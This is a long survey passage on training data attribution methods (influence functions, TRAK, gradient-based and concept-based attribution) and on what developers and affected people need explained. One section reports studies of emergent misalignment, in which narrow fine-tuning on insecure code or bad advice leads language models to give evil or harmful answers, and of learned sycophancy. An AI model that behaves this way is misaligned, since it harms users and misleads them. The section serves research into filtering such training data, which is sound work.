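Sindlinger and colleagues removed repeated sentences before training, which cut their corpus by more than half. But a fact can also recur in different wordings, as Marie Curie's birthplace might in dozens of articles. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how this kind of repetition affects attribution. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, on invented facts, such as the value that a made-up function always returns. The function names were new tokens, so the model could only have learned these facts from the fine-tuning documents.

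TRAK, which compares compressed gradients and corrects for curvature, ranked the right document first about 90 per cent of the time when there was one document per fact. With fifty documents per fact, it recovered fewer than 10 per cent of them. EK-FAC's recall fell from 70 to 45 per cent, and every other gradient-based method stayed below 35 per cent throughout. Yu and colleagues then added distractors, documents that copied the wording of the test question but described an irrelevant function. These reduced TRAK's recall to almost zero and also lowered EK-FAC's. On a harder task with invented rules for sorting objects, no gradient-based method exceeded 32 per cent. BM25 did well on both tasks because the function names and rule words were distinctive.

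They traced much of the failure to the way methods score a whole document. The evidence for a fact may lie in a few tokens, but the usual score averages over all of them. The usual loss also shrinks the gradient of any token that the model already predicts confidently. If p is the probability of the correct token, the loss is −log p. Yu and colleagues replaced it with the negative log-odds, −log(p/(1 − p)), and the two gradients are related by

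gradient of −log p = (1 − p) × gradient of −log(p/(1 − p))

At p = 0.99, the usual loss's gradient is only a hundredth of the new loss's. Under the usual loss, a well-learned answer therefore contributes almost nothing to the document's score, while a hard-to-predict name can dominate it. The new loss moved one document that taught a sorting rule from 1,499th out of 1,500 to 12th.

The two problems combine in GradDot, which uses plain dot products of gradients. On the function task with distractors and fifty documents per fact, its recall was 1 per cent. Counting only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document raised it to 30 per cent, changing the loss raised it to 35 per cent, and doing both raised it to 100 per cent. Across six methods and all the tasks, the two changes together added between 35 and 72 percentage points on average.

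Yu and colleagues then ran a removal test on an existing benchmark of real facts. When they removed the documents that TRAK ranked highest and retrained the model, accuracy on the facts dropped by 8 per cent with the usual loss and by 40 per cent with the new one. Using both the new loss and token selection increased the drop from 30 to 46 per cent for EK-FAC and from 7 to 23 per cent for GradDot. Selecting the top tokens made little difference in this test, so the new loss looks like the more general improvement. However, all the questions had one-token answers, and users who don't already know of any supporting documents have no obvious way to choose how many tokens to keep.

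A well-learned document's tiny gradient can correctly reflect a small deletion effect. A model trained on fifty documents about a fact would probably still get the fact right if any one of them were removed. But it wouldn't if all fifty were removed. As with the duplicate records in dataset B, even perfect estimates of each document's deletion effect can miss a group of documents from which the model learned something.

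### Unfinished training

The most direct test of an influence function is to delete one training example, retrain the model and compare the result with the estimate. The two agree well for logistic regression, but often don't for neural networks. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, found three main reasons for the mismatch.

Retraining can end at a different solution, and if developers stopped the original run early, part of the change comes from the extra training. Researchers also add a constant to the curvature to make it invertible, which penalizes large parameter changes. For most networks, the errors from extrapolating along a straight line and from approximating the inverse were at least ten times smaller than these effects.

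Suppose training on dataset B stops early, when w₂ is 0.5 instead of its final value of 0.8. The prediction at (0, 3) is then 1.5. If we delete one of the four records and continue training to the end, w₂ settles at 0.75 and the prediction rises to 2.25. Because of the extra training, the record seems to have lowered the prediction, when it actually raised it.

Bae and colleagues therefore propose comparing influence functions with a different quantity, the proximal Bregman response function, which Grosse and colleagues later used to check their own estimates. For a deleted example z, this function takes the parameters θ that minimise

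Σ D(new output, old output) − L(z, θ) + (λ/2) × ‖θ − θˢ‖²

θˢ are the parameters at which training stopped. D measures how far the model's output on each training example has moved from its output at θˢ. For a squared error, D is the squared difference between the two outputs. The last term penalises moving the parameters far from θˢ. Without the middle term, the minimum is at θˢ, so the parameters don't change unless we remove an example.

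In the example, if we set λ to 0 and treat the ridge penalty like another training loss, w₂ moves from 0.5 to 0.375 and the prediction falls by 0.375. The influence formula estimates a fall of 0.3, which is close and has the right sign. Bae and colleagues also found, in experiments on several kinds of network, that influence functions matched this quantity well even when they failed to predict the results of retraining.

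This is a good defence of the formula, but it limits what a user can conclude from it. A developer looking for mislabelled examples may only need to know which ones influence the finished model. However, a match with the other quantity doesn't show what the model would have done if it had been retrained without a particular document. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the original influence function also performs poorly in practice.

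The question is even harder when a system's behaviour affects its later training data, as with the game-playing agents. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) points out that changing one training example can then change the examples that follow. An estimate based only on the recorded data omits this effect.

### Random variation between training runs

Two training runs on the same data usually produce different models, because the initial parameters and the order of the examples are random. So if we delete an example, retrain once and see a change, the deletion may not have caused it. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) argue that the effect of deleting an example is noisy but still meaningful. They propose comparing the range of models that training could produce with and without the example.

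The noise can make a direct test require an impractical number of training runs. Suppose outputs vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1, and deleting an example changes the average output by 0.01. With n runs on each dataset, the standard error of the difference between the averages is √(2/n). To reduce it to half the effect, we would need 80,000 runs with the example and 80,000 without it. Deleting a large group of examples has a bigger effect, which is one reason to test groups instead.

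Removing a training example can also have effects that the average doesn't show. In a small regression problem, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a training point whose removal changed the average prediction only modestly but made predictions differ sharply between retrained models. The linear datamodeling score measures only average effects, so it would largely miss this. Mlodozeniec and colleagues suggest versions of the score that also compare the spread of the outputs.

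One mathematical result is more favourable to influence functions. Under certain conditions, estimates that follow a training run step by step provably approach the influence formula as training continues, even if the loss has many minima. The conditions include a step size that shrinks in a particular way and a run that settles at a minimum. In a small regression test, the correlation between the two estimates reached about 90 per cent late in training. This helps to explain why the formula can work for neural networks, but a large language model whose developers stop training early may not meet the conditions.

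An estimate from one run can also depend on the order of the data. *f-INE* (2025) reports that influence functions, TracIn and TRAK all gave inconsistent scores when the order changed. In one case, the first training example of a class scored high if it came early in training and much lower if it came late. Both scores may be accurate for their own run, but a developer who uses one to decide which data to delete before the next run could make the wrong choice.

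### Errors in following a training run

Methods that follow a single training run avoid much of this noise because they estimate only how that run would have changed without a given example. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested the accuracy of these estimates in *How Faithful is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* They removed an example from a single training step, replayed the remaining steps with the same batches and measured the change in loss. They then compared the ranking of examples by measured change with the ranking the methods estimated.

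Existing methods use formulas that assume plain gradient steps, but most developers train language models with AdamW. Deng and colleagues developed AdamW-influence to correct this mismatch. The table gives the rank correlation with the true effects for AdamW-influence and the older formula, at the highest and lowest learning rates (step sizes) the team tried for each model.

| Model and training data | Learning rate | AdamW-influence | Older formula |
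|---|---|---|---|
| Small image network, handwritten digits | 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, instructions | 0.000006 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| | 0.0000005 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

AdamW-influence was better in every case, but it still ranked examples poorly at the higher learning rate for the image network and Llama. Most of the remaining error came from treating each training step as linear. That error grows with the size of the steps and the number still to come, so the estimates were nearly perfect for examples seen close to the end of training and much worse for early ones. This is discouraging for pretraining, where most examples are followed by a very large number of steps. Deng and colleagues did not test models with more than about a billion parameters.

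Estimating an example's effect only a few training steps ahead can be just as useful for choosing training data as estimating it over the whole run. Deng and colleagues selected examples this way during training, and it worked as well as or better than selecting them with whole-run estimates in all four of their settings.

### Disagreement between methods

Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods with one another. The methods used gradients, the model's internal states, similarity scores from a separate text-comparison model, or counts of shared words. The researchers fine-tuned seven models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on five datasets each. Every method then ranked the same 1,000 training documents for each model and dataset.

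Rankings based on gradients had almost no correlation with rankings from the text-comparison models. Gradient-based rankings with and without a curvature correction were also nearly uncorrelated with each other. These patterns changed little from one model or dataset to another. The methods disagreed partly because BM25 often picked documents that shared the same standard instructions, whereas gradient-based methods tended to pick documents with a similar structure or kind of answer.

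Schoenegger and Roth are more optimistic about agreement between methods on pairs of documents. For each test question, they trained a small predictor that used one method's scores for two documents to guess which of them another method would rank higher. It worked well between the gradient-based methods, including those whose overall rankings were nearly uncorrelated. They conclude that methods can agree on the relative importance of documents without agreeing on the full ranking.

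The problem with this conclusion is that the predictor can learn to reverse an order, so two methods with exactly opposite rankings would pass the test perfectly. One of the correlations they report, Kendall's τ, is the share of pairs that the two methods rank in the same order minus the share they rank in the opposite order. If the predictor does well on each question but the average correlation is close to zero, the methods probably agree on some questions and reverse each other on others, which would make one a poor substitute for the other.

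The comparison doesn't show which method is right, because it includes no retraining. But the choice of method matters if attribution is used to decide who gets paid for their data or who gets blamed for a model's behaviour. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could try several methods and report only the one that supports their claim.

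## Methods that combine input-level and training-level explanation

Training feature attribution scores the parts of training examples by their effect on one prediction. It tries to provide information that rankings of training examples and saliency maps each leave out. Even a perfectly accurate ranking of training examples wouldn't show which part of each example mattered. A saliency map may highlight a zebra's stripes, but it can't show whether the network learned about stripes from zebras or from something else.

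In the ridge regression example, we can split a prediction exactly, as Bacha and George do for their version of dataset A. At the input x, feature k of training record i contributes

yᵢ × xᵢₖ × xₖ / (Sₖ + 1)

where yᵢ is the record's label, Sₖ is the sum of the squares of feature k over all the records, and the 1 comes from the penalty. At (0, 3), the second feature of the record (0, 2) contributes 2 × 2 × 3/5 = 2.4, which is the whole prediction, and everything else contributes 0. In dataset B, each of the four duplicate records contributes 0.6. Deleting one of them lowers the prediction by only 0.15, so these contributions show how the records make up the prediction and not what would happen without one of them.

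### Mapping the pixels of a training image

Deep networks have no such exact split, so Bacha and George combine two approximations. They first score each training image by the cosine between two gradients of the loss with respect to the parameters, one for the training image and one for the test image:

S = cos(∇L(test), ∇L(train))

This is GradDot with both gradients scaled to length 1, so a positive score again means that learning the training image should help with the test image, and a negative score means that it should hurt. They then treat S as the number to explain and differentiate it with respect to the pixels of the training image:

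map = ∂S / ∂(training pixels)

Each pixel's value is the rate at which the score would change if that pixel changed slightly. The method averages the maps of 50 noisy copies of the training image to reduce speckle, as in SmoothGrad.

Suppose an image has two pixels, the first bright if it contains a person and the second bright if it contains a dog. For a linear model with a squared loss, the gradient is a multiple of the image, so S is the cosine between the training and test images if the model's errors on them have the same sign. Take a training image (1, 1), which contains both a person and a dog. For a test image (1, 0) of a person, S is 0.71 and the map is (0.35, −0.35), so brightening the training image's person pixel would raise S and brightening its dog pixel would lower it. For a test image (0, 1) of a dog, the signs are reversed. A heatmap that showed only the size of each value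 would look the same in both cases.

The same thing happens in a real network. Bacha and George fine-tuned ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on photographs of 20 kinds of object. For one training photograph of a person and a dog, the map highlighted the person when the test image showed a person and the dog when it showed a dog. An ordinary training-level explanation would give that photograph one score for each test image, without showing that a different part of it was responsible each time.

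Their choice of the cosine calls for some caution. They also tried influence functions, which often ranked outliers and unusual images first, while the cosine found images that looked like the test image. They preferred the cosine partly because its examples make sense to people. Making sense to people is a reasonable aim for an explanation, but an odd-looking image can still have changed the prediction.

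### Testing the maps by hiding pixels

To check the maps, Bacha and George trained a small network on 90 per cent of the training images in CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs. For each of 50 test images, they chose the 20 highest-scoring images from the remaining 10 per cent. They kept only the pixels with the highest map values in each image, filled in the rest with the dataset's average colour, and trained the network on the result for one step. They repeated this with randomly chosen pixels for comparison. A larger fall in the loss on the test image means the pixels they kept were more useful.

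| Pixels kept | Change in test loss, highest-scoring pixels | Change in test loss, random pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.156 | −0.083 |
| 20% | −0.078 | +0.083 |
| 30% | −0.042 | +0.074 |
| 50% | −0.066 | −0.009 |
| 70% | −0.100 | −0.079 |
| 100% | −0.218 | −0.218 |

The highest-scoring pixels did better at every level below 100 per cent, and the difference was statistically significant up to 60 per cent. So the maps contain information about which pixels help. But keeping the top 20 per cent of pixels helped only half as much as keeping the top 10 per cent, which is hard to explain unless the filled-in areas were affecting the network. The 1,000 pairs also share 50 test images, so the results are probably less precise than the significance tests suggest.

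A more basic limitation is that the network had never trained on the images used in this experiment. The experiment measures what one more training step on a new image would do, which is the quantity the cosine approximates. It doesn't show which pixels shaped the network during its original training. Showing that would require altering the training images and retraining the network from scratch.

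### Two wrong answers explained

Bacha and George show how the maps could help a developer find the cause of a mistake. In one case, a network classified a sheep as a dog. The two training images with the most harmful scores were a photograph of a dalmatian that looked a little like the sheep and a photograph of a dog and a sheep together, in which the map highlighted the dog. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by removing the dog and retraining.

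The other case is stronger evidence because the researchers planted the fault themselves. They added a red square to the bottom right corner of the training images of sheep, then trained a network to tell sheep from cows. The network learned to rely on the square and often misclassified sheep without one as cows. When applied to one of these mistakes, Grad-CAM mostly highlighted the sheep. It couldn't have highlighted the square, since the test image didn't have one. The most influential training images were sheep with the square, and the saliency maps for those images highlighted the square.

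They then varied the strength of the fault by training a new network on dogs, ships and cars for each of 17 settings, in which between 0 and 100 per cent of the training dogs had a coloured patch. As this percentage rose, the networks increasingly mistook ships with the patch for dogs, which is direct evidence that the patches in the training data caused the errors. For five such ships at each setting, they mapped the ten most harmful training images. The share of the highest-scoring pixels that fell inside the patch also grew as more of the training dogs had one. The maps therefore highlighted a cause that retraining had independently confirmed. However, the test images had the patch too, so an ordinary saliency map might also have found it.

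### Earlier work on text

The idea of combining the two kinds of explanation began with text, whose words are easier to interpret than the pixels of an image. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020) first asked whether the two kinds agree. They fine-tuned BERT on two tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another, which is called natural language inference.

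To check the influence scores, the researchers removed the 10 per cent of training examples that most supported a prediction and retrained the model. Its confidence in the prediction fell by an average of 6 per cent for reviews and 12 per cent for inference. Removing random examples lowered it by less than 2 per cent for reviews and hardly changed it for inference.

Han and colleagues then deleted one word from each test input and measured how much the list of influential training examples changed. If saliency and influence agree, deleting the word that most supports the prediction should change the list the most. This was true for reviews, where 65 per cent of the top examples stayed the same, compared with 84 per cent after deleting a word of middling saliency. For natural language inference, deleting the word scored as the strongest evidence against the prediction changed the list the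 most, and only 33 per cent of the top examples stayed the same. They suggest that single words explain little when the answer depends on how two sentences relate.

In one inference question, the model correctly judged that "The secretary encouraged the manager" follows from "The manager was encouraged by the secretary". The training example that most supported this judgment was the sentence "Because you're having fun" paired with itself. This example has nothing to do with managers, but its two halves share all their words, which suggests that the model may rely on shared words instead of grammar.

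To measure this, Han and colleagues plotted the share of overlapping words in each training pair against its influence and fitted a curve. The curve bends upwards if overlap is high among both the most helpful and the most harmful examples. The bend was about five times as strong for test pairs designed to have complete overlap as for ordinary pairs. But it was the same whether the model answered that the second sentence followed from the first or that it didn't. So the measure can show that overlap is common among influential examples, but not whether overlap decided a particular answer. Han and colleagues call such a pattern necessary but not sufficient evidence that the model used a shortcut.

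Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, introduced the name training-feature attribution. They find the training texts that most influenced a prediction, then score the words in them, for instance by the gradient of the influence with respect to each word. They find single suspicious words by counting which ones rank highest most often across many influential texts. A person reads the highlighted texts to find broader patterns.

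They tested this on film reviews that contain a numerical rating such as "8/10". Replacing the rating with an extreme one that contradicted the review changed the model's answer in 38 per cent of cases, so the model clearly used ratings. Integrated Gradients ranked a number among the top five words in 78 per cent of the reviews. Combined methods did so in 48 to 99 per cent, depending on how they chose the training texts and scored the words. A developer who didn't already know that the model used ratings couldn't have told which combination to trust.

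The method also found faults that nobody had reported. In one dataset of yes-or-no questions, a question such as "Is veterinary science the same as veterinary medicine?" had influential training questions of the same form, such as one about whether basil is the same as sweet basil. Pezeshkpour and colleagues then changed test questions from "Is X the same as Y?" to "Is X different from Y?" This should have reversed every answer, but only 23 per cent of the model's answers reversed. The experiment confirms the fault whether or not the attribution scores were accurate.

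The user test was small but encouraging. Nine graduate students who worked on language or machine learning looked for words that the researchers had planted in the training reviews, such as particular first names. For each task, a student saw ten misclassified reviews with one kind of explanation and could try new inputs on the model.

| Explanation shown | Planted words found | Inputs tried | Minutes spent |
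|---|---|---|---|
| Influential training reviews | 3.7% | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Highlighted words in the test review | 31.6% | 22.1 | 8.2 |
| Highlighted words in influential training reviews | 47.0% | 28.6 | 10.1 |

Most of the students who saw only whole training reviews gave up early, which supports the complaint that such lists leave too much work to the reader. Students did best with the combined method, but they also tried more inputs and spent more time with it, so the explanation may have helped partly by giving them more to test. With only nine people, the difference between 32 and 47 per cent is also very uncertain.

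### Tracing a concept instead of an answer

Highlighting works poorly for properties that no particular word or pixel carries, such as flattery. Another approach is to train a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to detect a concept from the network's activations, the numbers each layer produces for an input. The probe's weights define a direction in which the activations move when the concept is present.

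Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, used TRAK to trace a concept probe's answers to training images. They trained image classifiers on a tenth of ImageNet and fitted probes to detect the concept "snake". They then removed the 10,000 images with the highest attribution scores for the concept, retrained the classifiers and fitted new probes. The new probes detected snakes as accurately as the original ones.

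Konz and colleagues conclude that the concept doesn't depend on a few special images. That may be right, but the training set had only about 2,200 pictures of snakes, so accurate scores could have led them to remove every one. They still trained the new probes on the full set of snake pictures, and the probes could have learned to recognise snakes from scales, curves and other general features that the classifier had picked up elsewhere. So we can't tell from the result whether the attribution scores were wrong or the concept was easy to relearn. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026) has a similar aim but uses a different attribution method and a network that tells individual gorillas apart.

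Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, put the direction into the influence function itself. Let a(x) be the activations at one layer for the text x, and v the direction for a concept. The influence of the training example z on the concept is

−∇(v · a(x))ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

where the gradients are with respect to the parameters and H is the curvature. With this sign, a positive score means that giving z more weight would strengthen the concept. The only difference from an ordinary influence function is that v · a(x) replaces the loss on a test answer. This should make the score depend less on the wording of that answer, though the method still needs some text x on which to measure the concept.

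Kowal and colleagues also describe two cheaper methods. Projection Difference compares the activations for the answer y in the training data with those for the answer y′ that the model would give by itself:

v · (a(x, y) − a(x, y′))

Vector Filter scores each training answer by v · a(x, y), without subtracting the score of the model's own answer. Suppose v represents harmfulness. One training answer scores 5 on a prompt where the model's own answer also scores 5, and another scores 3 where the model's own answer scores 0. Vector Filter ranks the first training answer higher. Projection Difference subtracts the score of the model's own answer, so the first gets 0 and the second gets 3, which makes more sense if we want to know what training would change.

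Kowal and colleagues derive both methods as approximations of Concept Influence. The derivation replaces both the curvature and the matrix that links the test text to the training example with the identity matrix, then treats a gradient as proportional to a difference in activations. Because of these simplifications, good results from Vector Filter are only weak evidence that the full formula is accurate. But Vector Filter is much faster. Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with Vector Filter, 142 with Projection Difference and 1,170 with Concept Influence, not counting the time to compute the curvature.

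### Filtering training data by concept

The main experiments concern emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad data, such as code with security holes, makes it behave badly in unrelated conversations. Kowal and colleagues used four datasets, each half harmless and half bad. The four kinds of bad data were extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code and wrong solutions to maths problems. They scored every example by its influence on an "evil" direction, removed the highest-scoring or lowest-scoring examples, retrained the model and had another model rate the retrained model's answers for evil from 0 to 100.

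For Qwen2.5-7B, Concept Influence separated the examples better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. For the insecure code dataset, Kowal and colleagues report an evil score of about 1 after training on all the data and about 10 after training on only a small set of the most influential examples. The methods that need less compute were competitive when the training data resembled the test questions, as with medical advice, but were unreliable on the maths mistakes. For sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user, Projection Difference did best on two of the datasets.

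They also tried to show what the influential examples had in common, using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, few of which are active at once. The test text was a violent answer to a question about revenge that also mentioned identity checks and speech laws. Influence functions ranked groups of examples about legal terms and tax relief highest, while Concept Influence favoured groups about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime. Identifying these shared topics comes closer to explaining why an example mattered. However, the features came from a Gemma model, not the Qwen model under study, so they describe the topics of the training data but not necessarily what Qwen learned from it.

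Vector Filter, the simplest method, worked best on real conversations. Training Qwen2-7B on the full OpenAssistant dataset raised its score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. When Kowal and colleagues used only the 5 per cent of the data that Vector Filter ranked safest, the model again scored 67 for instructions but only 0.8 for evil. Concept Influence did slightly worse than ordinary influence functions on the smallest subsets and better on those above 10 per cent of the data. Choosing a good direction may therefore matter more than precisely estimating influence on it. This is consistent with their finding that scores from the three methods that use the direction generally agreed more with one another than with those from ordinary influence functions.

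In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) ran similar experiments with influence functions on data consisting entirely of bad advice, so that a method couldn't succeed just by telling good advice from bad. A model trained on wrong career advice gave misaligned answers 45 per cent of the time. Removing the most influential fifth of the examples lowered this to about 40 per cent, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55 per cent. Removing a random fifth made almost no difference.

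The study could not explain what made the influential examples special. A language model rated the examples for wrongness, potential harm, the user's vulnerability, subtlety and overconfidence. Wrongness and overconfidence correlated moderately with influence, but choosing training data by these ratings had a weaker effect than choosing it by influence. Influence rankings also differed between models, and for career and educational advice they were sometimes negatively correlated. An explanation of why an example mattered to one model may therefore not apply to another.

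Success on emergent misalignment may not carry over to more ordinary behaviour. After one stage of training, OLMo 2 7B had begun to comply with some harmful requests that it used to refuse. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* found that removing the training examples flagged by a probe significantly reduced this compliance. But in the Alignment Forum post *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, removing data selected by probes, EK-FAC or a language model judge worked no better than removing data at random for most behaviours. For example, the model said "Your feelings are valid" just as often after the researchers removed the 10 per cent of documents that these methods selected, even though fewer than 0.2 per cent of documents contained the relevant words. The researchers could reproduce many of the model's general habits by training on a narrow part of the data, which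 suggests that many different examples can teach the same habit.

### Errors from both parts

A saliency map of a training image is meant to show which pixels account for the image's influence score. The map can mislead either because the score is wrong, even if the map explains it accurately, or because the map highlights the wrong pixels. Pezeshkpour and colleagues acknowledge that their method inherits the known problems of both methods it combines.

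Both kinds of error can occur at once. Suppose we add a record at (0, 3) with the label 2.41 to dataset A, whose model already predicts 2.4 there. If we explain the loss at (0, 3), where the true value is 3, the record's cosine score is 1, the highest possible. Yet deleting the record would change the prediction by less than 0.01. With a label of 2.39 the score would be −1, so a change of 0.02 in the label moves the record from most helpful to most harmful by this score. The map also fails. It is blank because the record has the same input as the test point, which puts the score at its maximum or minimum, where every slope is zero.

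*DualView* (Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues, 2024) replaces the last layer of a network with a support vector machine, which avoids the need for gradients with respect to the parameters. A support vector machine is a classifier whose decisions depend only on the training points at or inside its margin, the zone around the boundary between classes. Each of these points contributes a weight times the dot product of its features and the test image's features. This gives short lists of training images, and a saliency method can then highlight the parts of a training image and the test image that account for their match. But the scores describe only the substitute layer. They leave out the influence that all the training images, including those with a score of zero, had on the earlier layers.

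Concept methods avoid some of these errors but introduce others. If most of the examples someone chooses to define "evil" are also rude, the direction may partly represent rudeness. Even an accurate influence score for that direction could then lead a developer to remove training examples that are rude but harmless. Retraining on the filtered data and testing for harm and rudeness separately would reveal the mistake.

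## What developers, users and affected people need explained

Whether an accurate explanation is useful depends on what the person receiving it wants to know and what they can do about it. Beaudouin and colleagues give the example of a partly self-driving car that doesn't slow down for a cyclist. The driver needs to know that the car hasn't recognised the cyclist, so that she can take over. An engineer needs a more detailed record to find the bug, but the driver couldn't use it.

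### Developers

Developers can change the training data, so training-level explanations ought to suit them best. In *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*, Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024) asked what developers would want from a tool that provides these explanations. In 2023 they interviewed ten people who worked with machine learning in fields such as health care, human resources and autonomous vehicles. Six built models and four only used them. None knew about training data attribution.

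The developers mostly used standard architectures and spent much of their time on data. They blamed errors on missing or wrong labels, inconsistent units, outdated records and training data that no longer resembled the cases the model had to handle. One doubted that finding a single influential example in a large dataset would tell a developer much.

Thirty-one people with experience of building models took an online survey in 2024. They saw a mock debugging tool for a bird classifier and another for a credit scoring model, each with one wrong prediction to investigate. They could rank the training examples by the effect of removing them, changing their labels or giving them ten times the weight. They could also choose how to measure the effect and how many examples to see, up to ten.

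Participants chose to see ten examples in 64 per cent of cases, and some might have wanted more, since ten was the maximum. Nobody chose one or two, although most research on training attribution estimates the effect of removing a single example. Participants disagreed about which change to the data to consider, with 39 per cent of choices for extra weight, 38 per cent for removal and 23 per cent for a new label.

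The participants' written answers help explain the disagreement. Each developer had a hypothesis about the error and wanted information that would test it. Someone who thought the training photographs weren't varied enough wanted to add more, while someone who suspected certain examples were causing the error wanted to remove them.

The ridge regression example shows why one kind of score can't serve all these purposes. We can change one second-axis record in each dataset in three different ways and refit the model. Before any change, the prediction at (0, 3) is 2.4 in both datasets.

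| Change to one record | New prediction, dataset A | New prediction, dataset B |
|---|---|---|
| Delete it | 0 | 2.25 |
| Halve its label | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Count it ten times | 2.93 | 2.79 |

Halving the label has half the effect of deleting the record in A, but twice the effect of deleting it in B. This is because the other three records in B make up for a missing record but not for a wrong one. A developer who suspects a mistyped label in B and looks only at deletion effects will underestimate the mistake's effect.

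Explaining an error with a group of examples is also harder than listing the ten highest-scoring ones, because examples that repeat one another, like the four records in B, can matter much more together than you would expect from their separate scores. The participants wanted a group varied enough to give an overview of the error but small enough to inspect. Some also wanted to trace several similar errors together, because one wrong prediction may result from a wider fault.

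They also asked for reliability, but meant different things by it. Some wanted a group of training examples large enough for the scores to be trustworthy. Others wanted a small group, because a large change to the dataset might fix one error and alter the model's behaviour elsewhere. Current methods have trouble with both. Influence scores can change when the training examples come in a different order, and a score for one prediction doesn't show how changing the dataset would affect other predictions.

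Nguyen and colleagues recruited interviewees through their own contacts, and survey participants through contacts and advertisements on X and LinkedIn. The survey used imaginary jobs, and some participants tried every setting and submitted the one that improved the model most. Despite these limitations, the preference for groups is strong enough to take seriously. The even split over what to do with the examples is less certain, since a survey of 31 people could easily miss a moderate preference.

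### People who use a model at work

The four interviewees who only used models had less reason to care about training data. *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations* (Nguyen, Kortukov and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper on the same interviews, describes more fully what these four wanted. Two worked in human resources and used chatbots, and two worked in health. Their main difficulty was knowing when to trust the model. One asked a chatbot about unfamiliar subjects and couldn't judge the answers.

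A doctor who used software to read X-rays was curious about the training data but called looking into it "a luxury" because it takes time. The doctor also complained that a heatmap might highlight the base of the lungs for a diagnosis of collapsed lung tissue but not show why the model chose that over fluid around the lung. A developer could address this with a heatmap that explains the difference between the two diagnoses' scores instead of one score alone. The doctor would still need time to look at the map, and considered a back-and-forth with the software completely unrealistic.

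These users were open to seeing training examples that helped them do their work. The doctor wanted cases similar to the patient's, to help decide how far to trust the model. The chatbot users wanted examples that added information or helped them ask better questions. None of this requires influence scores, and a similarity search may serve these users better, as long as nobody presents its results as the cause of the model's answer.

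Users' interest in training data may also depend on whether they can change it. In *EXMOS* (2024), participants could configure the data used to train a model, and in the qualitative part of the study they said this helped them explore the system and gave them more control. The doctor couldn't change the training data. With only four users interviewed, we can't tell how common either attitude is.

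### People subject to a decision

Someone refused a loan needs different information depending on whether they want to change their application, contest the decision or object to the bank's use of the system at all. They usually can't change the model or its training data.

Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024), in *Information That Matters*, let people ask their own questions instead of testing a ready-made explanation. They recruited 24 people from a job agency and an apartment complex with mainly retired residents. Each participant considered either an algorithm that makes employment predictions or a health wristband used in the care of older people, and decided whether it should be adopted. Participants could question a researcher during two 15-minute periods.

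People who thought a system was risky asked about the intentions behind it, while those who saw little risk asked how it worked. A saliency map or a list of training examples might help answer some questions about how a system works, but neither can explain why an employment agency wants to use it. The answers participants received made them more confident in their decisions, although they had trouble judging how well they understood.

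Other researchers have shown people several kinds of explanation and asked how fair the decision seemed. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, compared four:

| Style | What the person learns |
|---|---|
| Input influence | how strongly each factor counted for or against them |
| Sensitivity | how much each factor would have to change to reverse the decision |
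| Demographic | the outcomes for people of the same age, sex, income and so on |
| Case-based | a similar person in the training data, and what happened to them |

The decisions and explanations were fictional, and all concerned people who got an unfavourable result. In one, a car insurer's computer denies Sarah the cheapest rate. The case-based explanation describes Claire, an earlier customer with a similar age and driving record, who had an accident the following year.

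In a lab study, 19 people read such cases and thought aloud. One objected that a worker shouldn't miss a promotion because somebody similar had later performed badly, since there might have been other reasons. The same person liked an explanation that included how much more income a loan applicant would have needed. Several judged fairness partly by whether the person could have done anything differently.

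The online results were less clear. When 325 people each saw 12 cases, all with the same style of explanation or all with none, the style made little difference to most ratings. Another 65 people saw an applicant whom four lenders or insurers had turned down, each giving a different style of explanation. These people gave case-based explanations lower ratings for fairness, most consistently in comparison with the sensitivity style. Someone who gets one letter from one bank sees only one style, as the larger group did, so the dislike of case-based explanations may matter less in practice than the comparison suggests.

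Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, repeated the comparison with explanations computed from a real model that predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend. The model was trained on data with a known racial bias, and the researchers trained a second version on data processed to reduce this bias. They assigned each of 160 online workers to one version and one style of explanation. Each worker judged six defendants, including two chosen because changing their race would have reversed the original model's prediction.

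The workers rated the original model as less fair than the corrected one and gave lower ratings to cases in which race could decide the outcome. The sensitivity style exposed these cases best because it showed directly that a defendant of another race would have received a different prediction. But this lowered the ratings only among workers who already considered using race unfair. A third of the workers thought using race was acceptable or had no objection to it.

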